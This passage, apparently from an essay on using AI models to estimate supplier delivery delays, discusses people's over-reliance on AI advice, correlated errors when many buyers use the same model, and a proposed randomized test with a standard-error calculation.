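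People don't always do that. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people followed AI advice that conflicted with their own judgement and with expert advice, and ended up worse off. They also cite an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced this reliance and made decisions more accurate. Alessa and colleagues cite a study of experts who accepted models' suggestions with little revision. So the buyer should write down an estimate before seeing the model's, because agreement between the two is good evidence only if neither has influenced the other.

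The comparison also depends on how many buyers use the same model. If a hundred buyers make independent errors, some will overestimate delays and others will underestimate them, but if they all use the same model with the same prompt, they may all underestimate B's delays. A model that is slightly more accurate than the average buyer on a single order could therefore do more harm across an industry, because nobody would have a different estimate that revealed the mistake.

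A company could test this by assigning orders at random to a buyer, a model, or a buyer who has seen the model's estimate. Each buyer would state the cost of a late delivery in advance, so the test could measure the accuracy of the estimates separately from the quality of the choices. The test would need many orders. If supplier B's true rate of late delivery is 10%, the standard error is three points after 100 deliveries, which is too large to distinguish 10% from 7% reliably. After 900 deliveries, it is one point. Few companies place that many orders with one supplier, so most would need to pool their records to find out whether the model's estimates are biased.
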